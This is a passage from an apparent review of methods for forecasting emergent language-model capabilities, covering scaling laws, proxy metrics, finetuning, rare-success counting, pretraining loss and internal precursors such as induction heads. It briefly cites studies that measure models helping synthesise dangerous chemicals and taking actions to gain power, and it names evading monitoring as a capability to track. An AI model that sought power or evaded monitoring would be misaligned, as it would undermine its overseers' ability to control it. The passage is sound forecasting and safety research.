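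These results show that not every threshold comes from all-or-nothing scoring. The evidence is narrower than four unrelated tests would provide, because two of the tests were similar exams and the other two were English and Chinese versions of the same mathematics problems. Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so a developer who tested often enough would have seen the ability while it was still weak. However, the flat scores before the threshold gave no warning of it.

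Pretraining loss helps somewhat with forecasting, because models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. So once a small model has trained long enough to cross a threshold, a developer can predict the loss at which a larger model trained on the same text will cross it. The first crossing still comes as a surprise, and Du and colleagues caution that further thresholds may or may not exist at lower losses. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), later researchers found that the link between loss and ability held even when they changed a model's design, as long as the training data stayed the same. But developers often change the data between models.

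More recent reviews fall between the two sides. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all of the reported jumps, and cites later studies that found sharp changes under smooth measures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a different score, subset of questions, or wording of the instructions. The subsets matter because an average over easy and hard questions can show a threshold that neither group shows separately.

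### The role of chance in training

Developers usually train one model of each size. A number called the seed determines the random values a model starts from and the random order in which it sees the text. Training again with the same settings but a different seed produces a somewhat different model. Zhao and colleagues asked how much of the dispute about sudden abilities comes from looking at a single seed.

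Researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained hundreds of models at each size, each with a different random seed. At many sizes, the models split into a group that handled the longer numbers well and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. As model size increased, performance improved smoothly for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others.

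As the models grew, the share in the successful group rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model of each size would most likely see failures until success became more common than failure, and then an apparent jump. The average over many seeds changed much more smoothly.

One change was in fact abrupt. No model below a certain size succeeded with any seed, but a few just above it succeeded very well. Most models succeeded only at a much larger size. Training small models repeatedly with different seeds could therefore reveal that an ability is within reach before a single larger model shows it. The replays of Lenski's experiment worked similarly.

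Training several models of the same size makes a developer less likely to miss an ability that appears in only some training runs. If the ability appears in 20% of runs, a developer who trains one model has an 80% chance of missing it, while one who trains five has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

Zhao and colleagues found the same two groups in a larger language model, Qwen2.5, in a version with half a billion parameters. Full training would have cost too much to repeat many times, so they erased the model's final layers, replaced them with random numbers and trained it again on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

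| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Result for the 80 models |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most scored near 0% |
| 10% | One group scored near 0%, another scored 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All scored around 25% or more |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the models near zero were failing to give valid answers. A Qwen2.5 model with three times as many parameters learned the format every time from the 10% mixture.

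The two groups remained under smoother scoring. In the half-billion-parameter model, the probabilities given to the right answers also fell into two clusters, and a statistical test put the chance of a split this clear at less than 1 in 1,000 if there were only one cluster. For the addition task, the researchers used the model's worst error on any single token, which changes smoothly, and again found two groups.

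These experiments used small models, and replacing the final layers is only a rough substitute for training from scratch. They don't show how much chance affects the largest models, which developers rarely train twice. But they suggest that a forecast should give the probability that a model of a certain size will have an ability, because there may be no single size at which the ability appears.

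### How well formulas have predicted test scores

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, its training data or the computation used. Such formulas predict pretraining loss well, and Wei and colleagues note that they have held for loss while computation grew more than ten-millionfold. Scores on particular tasks have proved much harder to predict.

Ye and colleagues trained a small neural network on 56,143 BIG-Bench results from 51 models in six families. They then asked it to predict results it had not seen. Scores ranged from 0 to 1:

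| Results the predictor had not seen | Typical error | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| A random tenth of all results | 0.05 | 95% |
| Certain model families on certain tasks | 0.08 | 86% |
| GPT-3's largest model | 0.13 | 70% |
| PaLM's largest model | 0.27 | 15% |

The predictor did well when it could fill gaps between known results. It did almost as well on the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, explaining 94% of the variation compared with 95% for the others. This was possible because its training data often included the same jump in a similar model. But it was barely better than guessing the average score for PaLM's largest model, which was much larger than the other PaLM models in the data.

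Forecasting a dangerous capability in a new leading model is much closer to the PaLM case. Some early testing would help. The typical error for PaLM fell from 0.27 to 0.17 when the researchers let the predictor learn from a tenth of PaLM's results. In other tests the predictor also forecast jumps that never happened, and Ye and colleagues describe overestimation as a common mistake.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported that task performance scales reliably. After they converted the loss to a suitable scale, scores followed a straight line for only 18 of the tasks (39%).

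On some of the other 28 tasks, models became worse as their loss improved, or their scores rose and then fell. Others had very noisy scores or no visible trend, so not all 28 showed sudden jumps. Wei and colleagues had found steady improvement in a similar minority of tasks, 58 out of 210, but the two findings are not fully independent because both studies used BIG-Bench tasks.

A task that looks predictable in one study may not in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. A test of common-sense questions gave one group an erratic curve and the other a clean one, though the groups had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On another test, one group's results showed no trend because its models had too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse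 which of two training datasets seemed better.

They caution that their evidence comes from only two projects and reflects current methods, which may improve. Their 39% is therefore best read as a warning to check each task separately, not as the chance that a forecast of a particular hazard will succeed.

Forecasting methods have improved since then. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's future scores from its past ones, without assuming that the scores follow a particular curve. The network also used the model's losses on individual tokens, which an average hides. On 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 points for a standard S-shaped formula. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data.

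An average error of two points could still hide large errors on some tasks. If the predictions were off by 1 point on 60 tasks and by 12 points on the other 6, the average would be 2. Someone worried about one hazardous skill needs to know the error for that skill, which is most likely to be large if the skill improves suddenly.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that task accuracy often follows simple formulas when researchers keep the training method fixed and change only the amount of computation. The formulas frequently fail when researchers compare models that different developers trained in different ways. Extra training on the test's subject can make progress look more regular, but it also makes general improvement harder to distinguish from preparation for the test.

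## Forecasting a hard skill from easier ones

If every current model scores zero on a test, the scores can't show which model is close to succeeding. Researchers have therefore looked for measurements that already differ between weak models and later change in step with the hard skill. They have tried easier tests, general factors that underlie scores on many tests, extra training on the task, very large numbers of attempts at it, and pretraining loss.

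Most of these trials involved harmless skills such as school mathematics, and most predicted results that already existed. Holding back known results can be a fair test, but researchers may unintentionally choose whichever version of a method happens to reproduce them. A forecast made before anyone trains the model is therefore stronger evidence.

### Proxy tasks and worked solutions

A proxy task is an easier test whose scores track those on a harder one. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that Zhang and others proposed in 2024 in *Proxy Tasks Are All You Need*. They compared several models' scores on a target skill with the same models' scores on many other tests, kept the tests that showed similar differences between the models, and combined the scores on those tests into a prediction. In their trial of how well models use software tools,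 the predictions correlated strongly with the actual results.

Such a correlation is fairly easy to find because general ability raises scores on almost every test, so many unrelated tests will rank models in a similar order. A search through many candidate tests will also turn up some good matches by luck. The method requires a few models that already have the target skill, so it can't be used this way to forecast the first model to acquire a dangerous capability.

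Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, kept the hard test but scored it differently. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a model with one billion parameters was so noisy that it seemed to get worse with more training. The researchers therefore stopped asking the small model to solve the problems. They fed it solutions written by a leading model and recorded the probability it gave to each successive token:

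**Weighted loss for a token = −ln(small model's probability) × weight**

The weight depends on how confident the leading model was in that token. Its purpose is to make the essential steps of the reasoning count for more than line breaks and numbering. Suppose a solution has just two tokens, a piece of formatting with weight 0.1 and a key step with weight 1, and the small model improves only on the key step:

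| | Formatting token | Key step | Average loss | Average weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 50% | 1.84 | 0.50 |
| After | 5% | 90% | 1.55 | 0.20 |

Ordinary loss falls by 16% and weighted loss by about 60%, so weighted loss is much more sensitive to progress on the part that matters.

Koh and colleagues then trained a small model and a 13-billion-parameter model on the same text. They compared the two at 15 points during training and fitted a curve relating the small model's weighted loss to the large model's score. They did the same with a 32-billion-parameter model. The average error was about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points on six tests of mathematics, science, engineering, common sense and programming.

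The researchers needed scores from the large model to fit the curve, and most of the points they held back lay between points they had used. So these results mainly show that the method can estimate scores between known points. In a better test of forecasting, they applied a curve fitted on one collection of text, unchanged, to models with one and seven billion parameters trained on another. The errors were again small. They tried only one other collection because training the two extra models took thousands of hours on advanced chips.

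Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also had models read worked solutions, but they recorded more than the probability of each token. One of their statistics is whether the solution's next token was among the model's top five guesses, and another is how evenly the model spread its probability over all tokens. They combined ten statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gave 80 measures. For each measure, the model's score is a weighted average over the solution:

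**Score = sum of (statistic × weight) / sum of weights**

They tested the measures on 18 models from six families, using contest mathematics, graduate science, professional knowledge and competitive programming. To imitate a new task, they repeatedly chose the best measures on four of the six benchmarks and then ranked the models on the other two. A rank correlation of 1 means that the predicted order was exactly right, and 0 means that it was unrelated to the real one:

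| What the researchers used to rank the models | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on web text | 0.36 |
| Koh and colleagues' weighted loss | 0.33 |
| The best single measure | 0.54 |
| The best combination of three measures | 0.78 |
| All 80 measures combined | 0.81 |

Koh and colleagues' method worked well when the small and large models had learned from the same text, but poorly across models that different developers had trained in different ways. A regulator would face this second situation when comparing several companies' models.

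A high rank correlation shows which model is better, but not whether any of them is good enough to be dangerous. Patel and colleagues came closer to answering that in another experiment, where they used measurements from early in a training run to predict accuracy later in the run. They extrapolated over an 18-fold increase in computation with roughly half the error of existing methods. An 18-fold range means forecasting after about 6% of a run, while there is still time to stop it.

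Neither team tried its method on a dangerous capability. The method has one advantage there, because the model only reads a solution and never has to produce anything hazardous. But someone must supply the solution. The owners of a solution for a chemical weapon would have to guard it closely, and nobody could write one for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

### Predicting from a few general factors

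A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used this to make predictions without training any new models. The method takes the published scores of about 100 models and reduces them to a few general factors, chosen so that they preserve as much as possible of the differences between models. With a single factor S, the chance P of success at a hard task follows an S-shaped curve:

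**P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bS))**

Within one family of models, S rises steadily with the logarithm of C, the computation used in training:

**S = c + d × log₁₀(C)**

The numbers a and b describe the hard task and are the same for every model, while c and d differ between model families because some developers get more ability than others out of the same amount of computation.

To see how this works, suppose that S is the sum of three easy test scores divided by 30, and that a = −6 and b = 1:

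| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Code | S | Predicted success at the hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 5% | 15% | 2 | 2% |
| Medium | 60% | 25% | 35% | 4 | 12% |
| Large | 75% | 50% | 55% | 6 | 50% |

If ten times more computation raises S by 2 in one family, the successor to its medium model should succeed half the time. If the same increase raises S by only 1 in another family, the successor would have S = 5 and succeed about 27% of the time.

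Ruan reports that several abilities others had called emergent follow smooth curves of this kind and can be predicted from small models. The method also used simpler tests to predict how well GPT-4 and similar models perform as agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own. The simpler tests involve no such actions. Performance as an agent is closer to a dangerous capability than an exam score is, since an attack on a network also requires a long series of actions. But GPT-4 had been public for more than a year, so people could already measure the abilities being predicted.

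Predictions like these are unreliable when only weak models are available. In the example, a forecaster whose models all have S near 2 sees success rates near 2%. The values a = −5.6 and b = 0.8 fit those rates just as well, but they predict 31% for the large model instead of 50%. The forecaster needs at least a few models that succeed more often to tell which curve is right.

General factors also miss specialised skills. The drug-discovery system that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules could not have taken a general-knowledge test. Similarly, a language model trained heavily in one hazardous subject could be far better at it than its general scores suggest. The 100 models are also far from independent.

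### Training a weaker model on the task

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether a developer whose models all perform at chance on a task could predict if the next generation would do better. Their method relies on finetuning, which is additional training on examples of the task. A finetuned model starts to succeed at a smaller scale than a model given only a few examples in its prompt.

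Finetuning could simply teach a skill that the larger model would never have gained by itself. The researchers dealt with this by varying the number of training examples. They fitted a formula to the way the starting point of success moved and used it to estimate where the point would lie without finetuning. Suppose that small models begin to succeed at these levels of computation:

| Training examples of the task | Computation at which success begins |
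|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 unit |
| 1,000 | 2 units |
| 100 | 4 units |
| 10 | 8 units (extrapolated) |

Each tenfold cut in examples doubles the computation required, so a model that gets ten examples should begin to succeed at about 8 units of computation. The developer can make this forecast without using more than 4 units to train any model.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, school mathematics problems, common-sense questions and judgements of whether a sentence is grammatical. In some cases it correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. They chose these four tests because large public models already did well on them, so this too was a prediction of known results.

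If the computation behind leading models grew tenfold a year, a fourfold lead would give about seven months of warning. That would be enough time to prepare some defences, but the method may not work across larger gaps in computation. Koh and colleagues tested finetuning in a comparison where the large model used about 13 times as much computation as the small one, and it was among the worst of the measures they tried.

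The method resembles growing *E. coli* in citrate for a few weeks to find out how close the strain is to being able to use it. Testing for a dangerous capability this way creates a risk, because a successful test leaves the developer with a model that has the capability and a set of examples that could teach it to others.

### Counting rare successes

A model that completes a task once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 attempts. Shengding Hu and others (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, proposed letting a model try until it succeeds. The number of attempts gives an estimate of even a tiny success rate, and the researchers extend the trend in these rates to larger models.

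Imagine that each tenfold increase in training computation multiplies the success rate by ten:

| Training computation | Success rate | Expected successes in 100 attempts | Expected successes in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.01% | 0.01 | 10 |
| 10 units | 0.1% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 100 units | 1% | 1 | 1,000 |

A developer who makes 100 attempts with each model will probably see no successes from the first two and perhaps one from the third. With 100,000 attempts, the trend is obvious, and the developer can predict a success rate of about 10% at 1,000 units. The estimate for the smallest model is still rough, because it rests on about 10 successes, and a count that small is typically off by about 3. The trend must flatten eventually, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

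Hu and others forecast the programming score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters before they trained it, and report an error of only 0.05%. Researchers have rarely made such forecasts in advance, but this one was for a small model and a harmless skill.

The method is practical only when software can check each attempt using little compute. It suits programming, where a program either passes its tests or fails, but not a biological procedure that a person must carry out in a laboratory, because nobody could do that 100,000 times.

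Erik Jones and others (2025) applied similar reasoning to hazards in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A company may test a model with a few thousand requests before release, after which users send it billions. Each request has some probability, usually extremely low, of drawing out a harmful answer. Jones and others found that the highest probabilities in a sample rise in a regular way as the sample grows, and they used this to predict what would happen with up to a thousand times more requests than they had tested. The behaviours they studied included helping to synthesise dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power.

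This method has been tried on dangerous subjects, and it predicts results outside the sample used to fit it. It estimates how often a single existing model will show a latent ability once many people use it. That is useful before a release, but it doesn't forecast what the developer's next model will be able to do.

### Pretraining loss as a general precursor

Unlike these methods, pretraining loss doesn't require the forecaster to pick a skill first, because it measures how well a model predicts text of every kind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it should become a shared measure of progress. He thinks most techniques for building AI merely harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data.

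*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". If that probability is 40%, the loss for this token is −ln(0.4), or about 0.92. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all tokens in the test text.

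OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, measured on some of its own computer code that it had kept out of training. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, lists the abilities that the company saw at different levels. The probabilities below follow from the losses:

| Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
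| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | More than about 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

These losses can't be compared with the threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found, because the test text was different. But in both cases, a small improvement in prediction accompanies a large change in what people can do with the model.

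One row of the table covers a dangerous capability, skill in cybersecurity, but OpenAI recorded it after the fact. Pachocki acknowledges that it was not obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as writing that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which levels. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before they began to solve them in quick succession, and it learned of the change by testing for it repeatedly.

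Pachocki's one real forecast is that more such abilities will appear when models reach a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. He bases it on a handful of earlier surprises. He adds that the company can't tell which abilities will appear, and that its current tests might miss them. Others can check the forecast, but it doesn't help anyone decide which hazard to prepare for.

Predicting when a model will reach a given loss is also harder than the smooth scaling laws suggest, because they don't indicate how quickly a company will obtain more computation and data or find better methods. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier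 rate but less than five months at the later one.

Part of the change could be measurement error. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though the blog's author doubts it. OpenAI used only a small amount of test text, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how it divides text into tokens, which can alter the loss even if the model has not improved.

### Why reinforcement learning breaks the link

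In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company and published its loss curve. He agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining. But developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it can't reflect anything a model gains at that stage.

To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal capability index, a single number that combines many benchmark scores. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), whose articles an AI system writes, lists these figures from his post:

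| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 140 |

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) gives the same figures for GPT-4o and o1, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same index scores for GPT-4o and o3. The table lists no loss values for the Claude models because Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves.

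GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. The mismatch is even clearer with GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower on the index than o3 even though its loss was 0.026 lower, a gap equal to more than a year's progress at the pre-2026 rate.

Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, while reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain kind of problem in one attempt out of 50. Reinforcement learning can build on those rare successes until the model solves most such problems. The developer measured the pretraining loss before this improvement, so the loss doesn't reflect it. Measuring loss again afterwards would not help, because the model is now trained to succeed rather than just to predict what a person would have written.

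Counting a pretrained model's rare successes at a hazardous task would help a developer judge whether reinforcement learning could make the skill reliable. If the model succeeds once in 50 attempts, further training could probably do so. If it never succeeds in a million attempts, reinforcement learning that rewards only complete solutions would have nothing to strengthen, though rewards for intermediate steps could still make the skill attainable, as they did for Lenski's digital organisms.

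Someone who relied on loss alone would have missed much of the progress between 2023 and late 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. During that time, most of OpenAI's progress came from the later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. Patel and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Among their 18 models, which had gone through various kinds of later training, loss on web text was a poor guide to which reasoned best.

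Pretraining still matters because it provides the knowledge and partial skills that reinforcement learning builds on. A model with a lower pretraining loss will usually gain more from the same later training, so loss is a reasonable precursor when developers keep that training fixed. When they change it, as they did between GPT-4o and o1, a forecast based on loss can be far too low.

### When a precursor becomes a limit

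Besides using loss to forecast, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Companies would then gain from keeping loss high while making their models more capable in other ways.

Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A company could also change a model's measured loss by altering how it trains the model or formats the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be highly capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on that text would be infinite. An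 auditor would notice this, but subtler versions would be harder to detect, and some changes to training also have legitimate purposes.

Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies could keep finding better training methods while a limit was in force, then advance very quickly if someone broke or relaxed it. They still support the proposal as part of a wider set of restrictions, and think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test text for all companies. Kaplan would rather track several measures at once, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

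The companies may not need a lower pretraining loss to reach the capabilities that worry them most. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI system that does AI research better than people.

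## Evidence from inside training runs

Benchmark scores and pretraining loss measure only what a model produces. Researchers can also save copies of a network while it trains and examine its internal parts. If one part always forms before a certain ability, that part could serve as a warning. The best-studied example involves the harmless ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

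### A circuit that forms in two steps

A transformer contains many attention heads, which carry information forward from earlier text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines one kind, induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Maria Keller" appears in a story and "Maria" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that "Keller" comes next. It does the same for any repeated pair of tokens, even a random pair that never occurred in training.

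An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a record of the token before it. In "Maria Keller", for example, the record attached to "Keller" is "Maria". When "Maria" appears again, the induction head finds the token with that record, "Keller", and copies it. A standard one-layer network cannot perform both steps, and Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in such networks. The previous-token head is therefore a component of the ability, at least in standard designs.

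"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 models through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for a large model is 1 to 2% of the run. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues then altered the design so that a single layer could do both steps. One-layer models now acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. In the smallest models, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, they could show only that the heads and the ability appeared together, based on about 15 saved copies per run. They acknowledge that a more basic change, such as learning to combine the work of several layers, could have produced both.

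### Predicting the date from the training setup

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether a developer could calculate when induction heads will form before starting the run. They varied the batch size, which is the number of passages a model learns from at each update, and the context size, which is the length of each passage in tokens. A simple formula fitted the results:

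**Updates until induction heads form = 574,000 / (batch size^0.37 × context size^0.62)**

For three possible setups, it gives:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | About 10,200 | 21 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | About 2,800 | 46 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | About 1,300 | 170 million |

With larger batches and longer passages, the heads form after fewer updates, but only after the model has processed more text. The formula's predicted times had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed times. The number of parameters, which ranged from 50 million to 7 billion, made no significant difference. However, the formula describes existing runs rather than forecasting new ones.

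The training text determines whether induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. Reliability mattered more than frequency, so two texts with the same number of repeated pairs could produce different results.

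A formula fitted to one task may not hold for another. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses a minimal network with three adjustable numbers and finds that the time until induction heads form grows with the square of the number of examples in each passage. But in Aoyama and colleagues' models, longer passages made the heads form in fewer updates. Discussing a similar conflict with another study, they suggest that longer passages supply more repeated patterns but also make the right earlier token harder to find. Which effect is larger depends on the task.

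### Forecasting each run from its own precursor

Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives one time for each setup, but networks that differ only in random seed acquire the ability at different times. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict those differences from the previous-token head.

Howe trained 30 two-layer networks with identical settings on an artificial language in which sequences recurred at varying distances. A network counted as having the ability once it predicted repeated sequences better than new ones by a fixed margin in two successive checks. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor counted as present when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a fixed score. Howe compared it with the training loss, using whichever loss threshold worked best in hindsight:

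| Warning sign | Rank correlation with the ability's arrival | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |

A lead of 975 steps is about 15% of the training the networks needed to acquire the ability. The loss ranked the runs equally well only because it changed while the ability was already appearing, and in one case the alarm came 25 steps late. Howe had planned to judge the two signs by rank correlation alone, which would have made them look equally useful. Small early improvements in copying repeated sequences were almost uncorrelated with when the ability appeared (−0.03).

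Howe used half of the runs to set a 300-step forecast interval, starting 825 steps after the precursor appeared. The ability appeared within that interval in all 15 of the other runs. A forecaster who ignored the precursor and always guessed the middle of the observed range could have been wrong by up to 875 steps.

Howe then fixed the rule, published it and applied it once to new networks with different settings:

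| What Howe changed | Arrivals within the interval | False alarms in networks that could not acquire the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network, fewer repetitions | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| A new artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

These blind tests are better evidence than most of the forecasts in earlier sections, but neither varied the speed of learning much. When Howe halved either the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) or the batch size, the delay between precursor and ability more than doubled, so a forecast based on a fixed number of steps would have failed.

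The proportion was much more stable. Across 80 runs, the precursor typically appeared after 84% of the time that the ability took to arrive, which gives a new rule:

**Arrival of the ability ≈ 1.19 × arrival of the precursor**

If the precursor appears at step 5,000, the ability should appear at about step 5,950. If the precursor appears at step 20,000, the ability should appear at about step 23,800, which makes the lead time four times as long. Howe found this pattern by searching through finished runs, then tested it on five new networks trained at a learning rate not used in the earlier runs. Howe predicted that the ability would take between 1.11 and 1.36 times as many steps to appear as the precursor, and it did in all five. Howe has no tested explanation for why the precursor appears about 84% of the way to the ability.

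A proportional rule gives little warning of anything that forms early in training. Suppose induction heads form 1.5% of the way through a 100-day run, or 36 hours in. If the rule held for them, their precursor would appear less than six hours earlier.

### A precursor that was useful for something else

Howe tested for false alarms on 15 networks in which the ability would never appear, and found none. Ten of them learned the same language without any repetition, so nothing in their training encouraged induction. The other five had only one layer, so they could not form the circuit.

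In this language, a previous-token head was useful only for induction, because the current token otherwise contained all the information needed to predict the next one. This is partly why the head was such a good sign of induction in the ten two-layer networks. Howe had expected the networks to develop one even without induction.

Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which the next token also depended on the previous one. A previous-token head now helped with ordinary prediction, whether or not the text contained any repetition. Howe trained ten networks that could acquire induction and ten that could not:

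| Warning sign | False alarms, first language | False alarms, trap language |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head alone | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Previous-token head plus early copying | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In the trap language, the precursor appeared in every network, including all ten in which induction could never follow. Its likelihood ratio was therefore 1, so its presence did not help predict induction, even though induction required it. The precursor head had a function independent of induction.

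Pairing the precursor with a behavioural sign removed the false alarms. Howe had decided beforehand to raise the alarm only when a network had a previous-token head and, at the same check, showed a slight improvement in copying repeated sequences. In the ten networks that could acquire induction, the order of the combined alarms exactly matched the order in which induction arrived, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The behavioural sign alone also gave brief false alarms in two runs.

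But slight copying is already a weak form of the ability. A combined alarm for a dangerous capability would likewise go off only once the dangerous behaviour had begun. That could still leave developers time to act, but it would be early detection more than prediction from a harmless skill.

The situation in AI probably resembles the trap language more than the first language. Programming, chemistry and planning are useful for so many purposes that models will acquire them whether or not a particular hazard follows. Howe recorded no false alarms from the combined alarm in 33 networks that could not acquire induction, but if its true false-alarm rate were 9%, that result would still occur about one time in 20. If the dangerous capability is rare, a rate of 9% would make most alarms false.

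### From small networks to leading models

Howe's forecasts cover a single ability in tiny networks, trained by one author on one consumer graphics card. Howe recorded the predictions in a public repository, so others can check them, but no outside body held the record. Nobody has tested the method on a leading model.

Public checkpoints from somewhat larger models support part of the result. Howe examined seven series of checkpoints from three model families, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2, and the precursor appeared before the ability in all three. One OLMo-2 checkpoint, saved after a billion training tokens, had the previous-token head and no sign of induction. But each setup had only one run, and the developers had saved checkpoints far apart, so Howe could use these models to confirm the order but not to test the forecasts.

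Other experiments by Howe show how easily a warning sign can fail when the training method changes. They used 466 runs in which the model learned the general rule long after memorising the training examples, a pattern called grokking. On ordinary runs, a combination of several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, with few false alarms. It failed on runs with altered training, because the alterations disturbed the signals that had prevented false alarms. Another sign seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but new runs showed that it was mainly detecting the altered training itself.

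The largest obstacle is that forecasters would need to know what the precursor is. Researchers have analyzed induction and learned which head it depends on, but nobody has a comparable account of how a model plans an attack on a network. Howe suggests that laboratories build their own collections of models that cannot acquire a given capability. If a supposed warning sign appeared in those models, it would be a false alarm, but someone would still have to propose the sign to test.

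### Old machinery in a new behaviour

The previous-token head keeps doing the same job, whereas exaptation involves reuse. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for such reuse in backtracking, which is when a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier step.

They compared the pretrained model Llama-3.1-8B with a version that other developers had trained to reason at length. A network represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, and a particular pattern in those numbers, called a direction, can stand for some feature of the text. Ward and colleagues found a direction in the pretrained model and added it artificially to the numbers inside each version:

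| Model that received the direction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | No backtracking |
| Reasoning model | Backtracking |

The direction existed in the pretrained model before backtracking appeared, and later training connected it to that behaviour. Ward and colleagues checked that its effect was not simply a response to particular words, though they do not claim to know everything it represented in the pretrained model. They think it is one of several directions that work together, so reuse explains only part of how backtracking arose.

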